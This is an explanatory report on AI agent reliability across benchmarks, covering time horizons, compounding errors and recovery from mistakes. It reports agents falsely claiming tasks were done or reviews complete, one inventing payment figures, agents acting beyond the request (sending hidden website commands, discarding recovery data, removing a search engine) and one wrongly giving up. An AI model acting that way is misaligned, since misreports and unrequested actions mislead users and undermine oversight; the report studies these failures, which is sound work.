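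In the final results, accuracy rose steadily across two years of models on both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways.

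Most agents handled broken tools well, but rewording the request lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA and did less harm on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few commands to choose from, so it often takes the same action even if it slightly misreads the request, whereas an agent on the open web can start a different search. Planning a trip across several websites is closer to GAIA in this respect.

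Agents have also become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but they are still poor at telling which of their answers are wrong. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent answers 79.2% of questions correctly but scores 0.57 on discrimination, where random guessing would score 0.5. A user who checked only the answers this agent was least sure of would miss many of the wrong ones.

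### Does reliability lag behind ability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy produced only small gains in reliability. Princeton's τ-bench results for two OpenAI models, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, support this conclusion but also give reason to qualify it.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Share of the gap to a perfect score closed |
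|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 48% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | about 40% |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 65% |
| Predictability | 0.70 | 0.84 | 49% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 17% |

Accuracy and overall reliability improved at nearly the same rate relative to how much each could still improve. Accuracy rose by 19 points out of a possible 40 or so, and reliability rose by the equivalent of 8 out of a possible 19. Outcome consistency, however, lagged far behind accuracy.

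Several of the metrics start so high that they can't rise much. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for coping with faults, and all of them score at least 0.91 for coping with changed formats. Those two metrics make up two-thirds of the robustness score, which is a third of overall reliability. The paper acknowledges these ceilings and says tougher disruptions might separate the agents better.

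The predictability figures distort the comparison in the other direction, because the Brier score rises with accuracy. An agent that always said it was 95% confident would score 0.64 with GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.81 with GPT-5.5's, though its confidence would be equally uninformative in both cases. That increase is larger than the one OpenAI's models achieved. GPT-5.5 did get better at telling its successes from its failures, with discrimination rising from 0.57 to 0.72, but a good part of its predictability gain probably counts its accuracy gain a second time.

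Outcome consistency also gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can book a trip. The least accurate agent on GAIA answers 12.9% of the questions correctly but scores 0.84 on outcome consistency, level with the best agents in the table. Another agent is right only 25.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for GPT-5.5, yet its overall reliability score is higher, at 0.82 to GPT-5.5's 0.79.

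Consistency can therefore stay flat while agents get much better. If an agent's chance of completing a task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0 and returns to 0.64. An old model that always failed a task and a new one that always completes it get the same consistency score. An agent that always fails scores zero on pass^k, so pass^k is the better measure for someone who wants the errand done.

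Rabanser and colleagues would answer that they separated reliability from accuracy on purpose. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe accuracy as how often an agent fails and reliability as how it fails. According to the paper, a good enough agent would automatically be reliable only if its accuracy were close to 100%, which agents haven't reached on realistic tasks. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the erratic and patchy agents do.

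The blog post also gives reasons why its argument might be wrong. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and very high accuracy might make the rest unimportant for many uses. Even if reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, it may not be improving slowly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The writers doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

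A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on unpublished papers, strongly recommends the preprint but questions the equal weights. A bank would care much more about harm than about steady running costs, while someone using an AI research assistant might not. The reviewer also points out that if some metrics rise and fall together, the overall score counts the same quality twice. The study relies on a language model to judge how harmful a mistake was, without establishing how reliable those judgments are.

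The evidence is also narrow and getting old. The study covers only two benchmarks, one of which has just 26 tasks, and it used a single harness for each, although the harness can change results greatly. In late November, Princeton still listed the same 15 agents, none of them running on GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. For models up to about the middle of 2026, the evidence supports fairly well the claim that consistency across repeated attempts at a task improved much more slowly than accuracy. The broader claim about reliability depends heavily on how the score is built, and the study can't show whether that claim holds for the agents people use now.

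### Random and systematic failure

The erratic agent fails randomly, and the patchy agent fails systematically. Outcome consistency shows roughly where a real agent falls between them. On τ-bench, an agent as accurate as GPT-5.5 would score about 0.48 on average over five attempts if its failures were purely random, and 1 if they were purely systematic. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83, about two-thirds of the way from 0.48 to 1. On GAIA it scored 0.60, roughly halfway between the 0.25 expected from random failure and 1. Both scores may overstate its consistency for an owner who uses settings with more randomness.

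Four models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, repeatedly attempted Artificial Analysis' office tasks, which are marked item by item. Artificial Analysis found that, depending on the model, 29% to 54% of losses were on items the model got wrong at every attempt.

That is far more than chance would produce. If a model got each item wrong at random 10% of the time, only 1% of its losses over three attempts would come from items it missed every time. The most likely reason for the repeated errors is that the models misread the screen. Reading errors caused at least 48% of the lost points for each of the seven models the company audited, and a model that misjudges where a line on a chart ends will probably misjudge it again.

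Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much. A retry can't fix an item the model always gets wrong. The model got the rest, between 46% and 71% of the losses, right in at least one attempt, so a retry could in principle recover them, but the user would have to know which attempt to believe.

A common way to choose an answer is to run the task several times and take the majority result. If there is only one possible wrong answer, a vote among five attempts raises the erratic agent's success rate from 80% to about 94%. The same vote leaves the patchy agent at 80%, because it repeats the same wrong answers. Voting may even do harm, since someone comparing five draft itineraries for Lisbon could easily take their agreement on the wrong date as a sign that the date was right.

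Some evidence suggests that systematic failure is also common in multi-step office work. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports on 18 models that each attempted a set of routine business tasks five times. The best, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks on all five attempts, and only about 60% even on the most generous scoring. It therefore succeeded in at most about one in six attempts at the remaining 48% of tasks, and most of its failures were on tasks it nearly always failed. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it benefits if companies believe their agents need more training and testing, but the pattern agrees with GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench.

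Systematic failures are easier to repair, since an engineer can reproduce them and try a fix. The agent's owner can also route the affected tasks to a person. But a new model may fail at different tasks. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with its successor on 711 identical business workflows. GPT-5.6 scored lower in every matched setting, although it does better on most public tests of agents. It also reliably failed some workflows that GPT-5.5 had reliably completed. In two-thirds of those failures, it took unnecessary actions, such as creating a duplicate record, or entered a wrong value. It hardly ever failed to find the information it needed.

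## How errors add up over a long task

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most long tasks, because each step is another chance to go wrong. This is probably the best-known explanation of why agents finish two-minute tasks but not two-hour ones. It depends on several premises, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

### The arithmetic

The argument has four premises:

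1. A task consists of n steps, and the agent completes it only if every step goes right.
2. The agent has the same chance, p, of getting each step right.
3. Success or failure at one step doesn't affect the chance at any other step.
4. The agent never repairs a mistake.

If all four hold, the agent's chance of completing the task is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would then complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100).

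| Chance of getting a step right | 25 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

The Lisbon trip has 25 steps if each row of its table counts as one, or about 100 if each row takes four clicks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged close to 300 tool calls per task on *OSWorld 2.0*.

To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, an agent has to get about 99.9% of them right. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is hard to see in a demonstration, because an agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. But that agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, compared with 693 for an agent that gets 99.9% right. A small improvement per step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the length of task an agent can handle.

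### Measuring length in human time

The formula is hard to test directly because a step has no standard definition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster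 than people on tasks they complete.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally, because the test had few tasks that long. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

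In November, METR published results from a new task set that includes much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original paper.

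The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in the human times were about as large as the differences between people's times.

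### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple version of the compounding argument could explain METR's early data. The model measures a task's length by the time a person would need, and assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, with a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. An agent with half-life h has a 2^(−t/h) chance of completing a task of length t, so it completes half the tasks of length h and a quarter of those twice as long. Forethought's edition of the essay justifies the model on the grounds that a task may require an agent to get past a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

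Under the half-life model, an agent should complete 80% of tasks that are 32% as long as its half-life, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. For GPT-5, that length is 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant risk would imply.

Ord no longer assumes that the risk is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a parameter, k, to the model, so that the chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

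With the 50% horizon held equal, the three values of k give these chances of success:

| | Task a tenth as long as the horizon | Task as long as the horizon | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Typical agent (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

The revised model puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 21 minutes, much closer to METR's 25. It also predicts more success on very long tasks than the simple formula does, but it limits near-perfect reliability to much shorter tasks. GPT-5 would complete 99% of two-minute tasks if risk were constant, but with k at 0.6 it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds.

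Neither figure is very trustworthy. Ord notes that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The curves are nearly the same in the middle, where most of the data are, but differ on the rare failures that matter most to someone buying a non-refundable ticket. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

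### Some tasks are harder than their length

A k below 1 can result from mixing different kinds of task, so it doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more careful as they go along. Suppose an agent has a long half-life on familiar kinds of task and a short one on unfamiliar kinds. It will fail some short unfamiliar tasks and complete some long familiar ones. The combined success curve will fall steeply at first and then level off, as Hamilton's does, even though within each kind of task the risk of failure stays constant over time.

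GPT-5's results support this reading. METR reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each task, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5 was therefore more patchy than erratic, in the terms used earlier.

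The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

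A single step can also be far harder than the rest. In one booking task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a promotional pop-up moves around the page. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved. A person can close it easily. An agent that can't get past the pop-up will fail the booking even if it would get 99.9% of the other steps right, and shortening the task wouldn't help unless that removed the pop-up.

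### Mistakes come in clusters

The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is least accurate when checked against data on strict completion and partial scores. Claude Fable 5.1's misses were concentrated in certain tasks, and the June results on *OSWorld 2.0* show the same pattern more strongly. The best agent had a partial score of 54.8%. If its misses were independent, it would complete about one task in 13 million (0.548^27.25), but it completed 20.6% of tasks.

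This calculation is rough, since checkpoints carry different weights and some tasks have fewer than 27. But even with ten checkpoints per task, the agent would fully complete only about one task in 400 if its misses were independent. A second benchmark, from Jang and colleagues, shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. Its live-website tasks have about six requirements each. If misses were independent, the best agent's partial score of 68.9% would imply a strict completion rate of about 10%, but the actual rate was 44.5%.

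Clustering has at least two possible causes. An agent may be good at some tasks and bad at others, in which case its failures have little to do with errors adding up. Or it may make one early mistake that spoils everything after it, as a wrong meeting date would on the Lisbon trip. The error then does more damage because the task is long, but pⁿ doesn't describe this risk because the steps don't fail independently.

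In either case, multiplying an agent's average success rate by itself greatly underestimates how often it will finish the whole job. The formula is better for showing how small, steady risks can add up than for forecasting an agent's score.

### What repair does to the formula

The formula changes most if the agent can fix its mistakes. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting mistake, the same as if the agent got 99.9% of steps right and repaired nothing. It would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time, instead of 37% without repairs.

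People constantly catch and correct their own mistakes. Someone who books travel for a living may well mistype a date or open the wrong email several times a day, but rarely sends anyone to the wrong city. Not every mistake can be corrected, since a traveller can easily redo a wrong search but can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* put little of their effort into correcting mistakes, so the pessimistic formula, which assumes errors go uncorrected, may fit them better than it would fit a person who slips as often.

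### When one mistake leads to another

Errors might also make later errors more likely. A language model chooses its next action based on the record of what it has done so far, and if that record contains mistakes, the model may keep making them.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needed almost no planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up the words it was given and add their values to a running total. Models became less accurate as the turns went by. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and this happened in larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. Today's leading agents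 reason this way, so the effect is probably weaker in them.

A long history can make an agent less reliable even if it contains no mistakes. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research on web agents that completed 40 to 50% of tasks when the history was short but under 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history. The models still had the information they needed, but most failures occurred because agents lost track of the goal or got stuck repeating themselves. When this happens, p falls as n grows, so the simple formula overestimates success on long tasks.

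The most detailed evidence about agents drifting off course comes from *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026). It uses records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using applications such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Notion. Tasks took about 20 turns on average. The paper focuses on the 515 cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the different outcomes, because both stayed the same.

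For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Lee scored each run from 0 to 1 on how closely its set of tools matched the list. A run lost points for omitting a listed tool or using an unlisted one.

Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, a difference associated with a chance of success about 5 percentage points higher. The gap was close to zero in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. After an agent used a tool that wasn't on the list, the chance that its next tool was also off the list rose by about 23 percentage points, from a baseline of 18%. Lee concludes that agents usually drift away from a working solution gradually, with each departure making another more likely, rather than failing because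 of one bad early choice.

The numbers also fit other explanations. An agent that has already made a fatal mistake may start trying unusual tools because nothing is working. Their use would then be a result of failure, and it would also show up late in the run. A single detour may take several calls in a row to the same unusual tool, which would make one detour seem to lead to another even if each had a separate cause. The score also ignores what the agent does with a tool, so an agent that books the wrong flight with the right booking command would get full marks for staying on course.

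Lee acknowledges that the study is observational, so some unmeasured difference between runs could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome. Lee proposes restarting the third of runs that have strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark, and estimates that this would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. That figure is a projection, because no runs were restarted in the study.

Drift could explain only a small share of the failures on this benchmark. In 65% of the combinations of model and task, the model failed all three attempts. These combinations account for about 85% of the failed runs, and the mixed cases that Lee studied make up the other 15%. Three attempts are too few to prove that a model can never do a task, so the true share of failures on tasks that a model can sometimes do is probably somewhat higher than 15%. But most of the failures seem to come from tasks that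 the models could rarely or never do.

The link between staying on course and succeeding was stronger on short tasks than on long ones, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that errors simply compound. Lee suggests that a longer task gives an agent more chances to recover, in which case extra steps can help as well as hurt.

### Software tasks are long too

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions to read files, write code, run it and revise it. A software project that takes a person a week surely requires more actions than booking a trip. If length were the main problem, agents would fail at such projects more often than at errands.

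METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with several other kinds of task, including driving and computer use, and found far shorter horizons for computer use than for software. METR had less detailed data for many of these fields than for its own software tasks. According to METR, horizons in the other fields were also growing exponentially, so the gap was in their length at the time.

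The two OSWorld tests allow a rough update. In June 2026, leading agents passed about 80% of the original test's tasks, which typically take two minutes, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of the newer test's tasks that take under 45 minutes. Their horizon, the task length at which they would succeed half the time, was therefore probably between two and 45 minutes. On METR's software tasks, the slightly older Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, at least 16 times as long. The tests differ in more than length, and the newer OSWorld test was deliberately designed with features that cause trouble, so the true ratio could be quite different, but only a very large correction would remove the gap.

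In the same data, the software curve is a poor predictor of performance on office work and errands. With a 12-hour horizon and k at 0.6, it predicts that an agent will complete about 81% of tasks that take 1.6 hours, the median length in *OSWorld 2.0*. Even at the bottom of Cotra's confidence interval, it predicts 71%. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, completed 20.6% of the test.

Longer tasks in that test were still harder on the whole. *OSWorld 2.0* classed a task as hard for agents if their average partial score was below 30%. By that standard, 76% of the tasks that take a person over two hours were hard, compared with 57% of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 44% of those under 30 minutes. But only 11% of the tasks in the shortest group were easy for agents (an average score above 70%). The percentages suggest that this group contains just nine tasks, so its exact figures mean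 little. The number of steps agents took rose with human time much more consistently than their failures did.

METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a program that can mark the result, so the long horizons don't reflect software work in general. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar split in the November update, where METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

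Companies' own records show a similar pattern. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that models could do with 80% success in real work at OpenAI and Google to the length expected from their benchmark scores. The expected length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact multiples are doubtful because Naam estimated the expected lengths from a general index of ability rather than from METR's tests. Still, these were research tasks inside AI companies, so the shortfall isn't limited to travel websites.

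Accumulated error partly explains why agents fail on long errands, but it can't explain why they manage much longer software tasks. Agents must either make more mistakes per step on errands or repair fewer of them. Mistakes are easier to repair in software, because a program that doesn't run produces an error message, while an airline's website will accept a valid booking for the wrong day.

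## Why mistakes in errands go unnoticed and unrepaired

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong (detection), find the step that caused it (diagnosis), and fix it before the task ends (undoing). Agents get help with all three in software work but usually get very little in errands, which may explain much of the gap in performance between the two.

### Code complains, bookings don't

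Programmers have spent decades building tools to catch and undo their own mistakes. A compiler, which turns code into a program the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Automatic tests run the program and compare the results with the right answers. Version control keeps earlier versions, so a programmer can go back to any of them. An agent can use these tools as often as it needs to, at almost no cost.

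| | A wrong line in a program | A wrong date on the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The program won't run, or a test fails | The airline accepts the booking and sends a confirmation |
| Diagnosis | The error message often names the file and line | The cause is an email the agent never opened |
| Undoing | Version control restores the old code | The traveller may have to buy a new ticket |

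One case in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real programming sessions, shows how quickly software can expose an agent's mistake. A developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was finished and working, and the agent answered that all ten parts were complete. When the developer tried the feature, an error message identified what was missing, a database column called "extra_ips". A traveller given a false report about a flight, however, may not find out until they reach the airport.

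But these tools catch only the mistakes that somebody designed them to catch. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the main project, but the developer's request was about a contributor's separate copy. The tests missed this because they checked only whether the code worked. An agent running an errand can make a similar mistake by doing the work properly and filing it in the wrong place.

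### Silent for 17 steps

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well agents detect, diagnose and undo their mistakes. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks, about two-thirds of which involve more than one application. Human annotators marked the decisive mistake in each run, meaning the first harmful action that the agent never undid. The researchers then replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake and let the same model continue from there.

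Only 19% of the decisive mistakes were slips in carrying out an action, such as clicking in the wrong place. In the rest, the agent misread something, planned badly or stopped at the wrong time. Mistakes like these leave the screen looking normal. They stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step.

In one run, an agent asked to audit a user's subscriptions skipped seven payment records at step 14 and invented the charges. It saved the invented figures in a memo and, about 50 steps later, put them in a draft post. To fix the error, the agent would have had to go back to the payment records and correct both the memo and the post.

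Without any hint, the models noticed a problem in 20% to 38% of attempts, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 went on to complete the task in 22% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 24%. To find out which stage of recovery failed, Hu and colleagues reran every attempt with two kinds of hint. One told the model only that it had made a mistake earlier. The other also gave the step, the application and the type of mistake. The first hint helped about a third as much as the full one, so the models often couldn't find a mistake even when they knew there was one. With the full hint, the leading models still failed more than half the time, so undoing a mistake is hard too.

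Agents also recovered less often from mistakes made longer ago. They could see only their last 20 screenshots, and no model recovered from a mistake made 25 steps earlier. But this result rests on few attempts, since the published percentages imply only seven for Opus 4.8 and fewer than five for GPT-5.5. The evidence is stronger that agents look in the wrong place. In 67% of attempts where the mistake was in a different application from the one on screen, they never went back to the application with the mistake.

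The recovery rates probably make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are. Because the researchers started from failed runs, they left out every run in which an agent made a mistake, noticed it and fixed it. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a fresh start and very likely corrected some of its own errors in doing so.

### What goes wrong in long errands

*OSWorld 2.0* sorts its agents' failures into five recurring types:

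- They miss information in the instructions, in the applications or in messages.
- They click on something that has moved since the last screenshot.
- They don't understand a specialised program or document well enough.
- They don't check the result, or they notice a problem and leave it.
- They forget facts they found early in the task.

Only the fourth type is a failure to recover from a mistake. The others cause mistakes, and most of them give the agent no sign that anything has gone wrong.

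In one task, the agent fills in a purchase-order form for an accountant while a manager posts the rules in a team chat. As the agent works, the manager allows an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. These changes make some of the agent's earlier decisions wrong, but the form looks the same as before. Claude Opus 4.7 missed a late approval even though notifications appeared on the screen, and the agents generally paid little attention to messages. GPT-5.5 also failed the task, but by overwriting a row it should have left alone.

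The expenses claim also went wrong without any warning. One agent submitted it after 493 steps and received a report number. The reimbursement website accepted the claim even though it had the wrong location for the daily allowance and lacked some of the supporting images. Because of these errors, it earned only a partial score of 76%.

In the hotel task with the moving pop-up, the agent noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it. It had to select a suite at Le Meurice in Paris on an imitation travel site called TravelHub, and after several failed clicks it remarked that the pop-up "keeps reappearing". The pop-up had never closed, because it kept moving in the time between the screenshot and the click. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for this delay. That is probably too strong, since one run of Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up. GPT-5.5 also reached the checkout,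 but by finding hidden commands in the website's code and sending them directly, which the user hadn't asked for.

All the models spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them, and Opus 4.7 spent about 5%. The agents failed more than four-fifths of the tasks, so the share wasn't low for lack of mistakes to repair. They spent roughly another 10% checking results, but evidently still missed many mistakes.

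Some repairs made matters worse. While making a presentation, GPT-5.5 ran into trouble with LibreOffice, a free office suite, and five times issued a command to shut down the whole program. LibreOffice then displayed an option to recover the open document. The agent chose to discard the recovery data, the only thing that might have undone the damage, and confirmed the choice at a second prompt.

On the imitation websites that Kerboua and colleagues built, agents often did most of the work but didn't finish. One collected the details for a sales order from two other applications and filled in the order, then ran out of steps with "Not Saved" still on the screen. Another created six files on its own computer but didn't get all of them into the online folder the user wanted, though it reported that one was missing.

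Running out of steps was fairly unusual for the better agents. The test ran five models in harnesses made for programming, and only 92 of their 633 failures (15%) reached the 50-step limit. In a simpler research harness, 52% of failures did. A higher limit would therefore probably help the simpler agents more than the better ones, which usually stopped on their own. Sometimes they stopped to ask a question or refuse the task, and in other cases they were wrong. For example, the agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 was asked to publish a page called "my summer vacation". It decided that the page didn't exist and gave up, while the other four found and published it.

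Jang and colleagues found the opposite problem in tasks with many similar parts, such as the tour of all 30 baseball stadiums. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often got stuck at the first stage, collecting schedules, and never reached the flights or hotels. Both scored zero on every task of this kind. Each action in such a run can be correct while the agent divides its time badly, and no website gives an error message for that. A person would probably notice after the tenth stadium that the plan wasn't going to work.

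Opus 4.6 reached the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks. In half of its 12 zero-score runs, it kept researching and never produced the document the user wanted. With twice as many steps allowed, it completed many more tasks, so part of the problem was a shortage of steps. In four of its seven zero-score runs, GPT-5.4 instead wrote a detailed and correct plan, then stopped after a few steps.

### Reporting "done" when it isn't

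Agents that don't notice a mistake will usually report success. Artificial Analysis reviewed 400 attempts at its office tasks that agents had finished but lost points on. In 349 of them (87%), the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. Most of the lost points came from misreading the screen, so many of these reports were probably honest errors, since an agent that has misread a chart has no particular reason to doubt its answer.

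False reports are common in other tests too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success in 76% of the runs they failed in AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday personal applications. This figure covers only agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. The paper also found that the rate of false success in customer-service tasks was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44% to 52% where it couldn't. This fits the idea that outside checks matter a great deal, but the tasks came from different fields, so the checks may not account for the whole difference.

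*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies user complaints, counts 679 reports of an agent claiming to have done something it hadn't, about 10% of the total. One user learned that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed them all. Complaints can't show how often this happens, because people seldom post about errands that went well.

In these cases the agent might not have known that it had failed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a failure that agents could have detected from their own records. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent had seen none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything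 or didn't mention the gap. The researchers had also hidden defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

Three of the five reviews were of computer code, so working with code doesn't protect an agent from this kind of mistake. Although a compiler will reject a broken program, there is no similar check for a review that leaves out a file. Protection depends on whether the particular task produces a signal when the agent gets it wrong.

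Asking an agent whether it has finished helps only a little. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that, when asked directly, agents often provide a status report they had omitted but don't correct one that was wrong.

### Experiments that improve recovery

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could recover from wrong actions. They took successful runs on Linux and Windows desktops and kept only those that gave the same result on every replay. They stopped each run partway, had a model take several wrong actions, and then handed the computer back to the agent. To check whether the agent had restored the earlier state, they replayed the rest of the original run and saw whether the task still succeeded.

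Agents that carried on as normal rarely got back to the earlier state. When the researchers instead told a model to restore that state, and gave it a screenshot of the state and some notes, success rose more than tenfold. So agents are much better at undoing mistakes than their ordinary behaviour suggests. But with that instruction, the model didn't have to detect or diagnose the mistake itself. The test also counts fixing the problem another way as a failure, so it may understate the starting success rate and overstate the improvement.

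In a second experiment, Bang and colleagues took tasks that an open model had failed and let it try again, either from the beginning or from just before its mistake. With only a few tries, it succeeded more often when it started from just before the mistake, but this advantage shrank as the number of tries grew. Bang and colleagues also warn that an agent that recovers badly can push a run further off course, much as GPT-5.5 did with LibreOffice.

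Training can help as well. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on examples of agents recovering from mistakes. Its recovery rate rose from 0.35% to about 10%, and its success rate on tasks started from scratch rose from 9% to 24.5%. When they trained it on flawless runs instead, that success rate rose to 14% but its recovery rate didn't change. Agents have mostly learned from flawless examples, and this result suggests that such examples don't teach recovery. But training on recovery examples did little to help the model recover from mistakes made 20 or more steps earlier.

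Some mistakes are much easier to learn to fix than others. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a model with similar training that was looking for a page about ticket delivery. It mistyped a search, saw the garbled words, selected them and typed the search again. In another example, a model without the training took over a run in which the agent had already changed a browser setting correctly but kept going. It removed Bing from the list of search engines, which nobody had asked for. The typing error was visible on the screen, but nothing there showed that the task was already finished.

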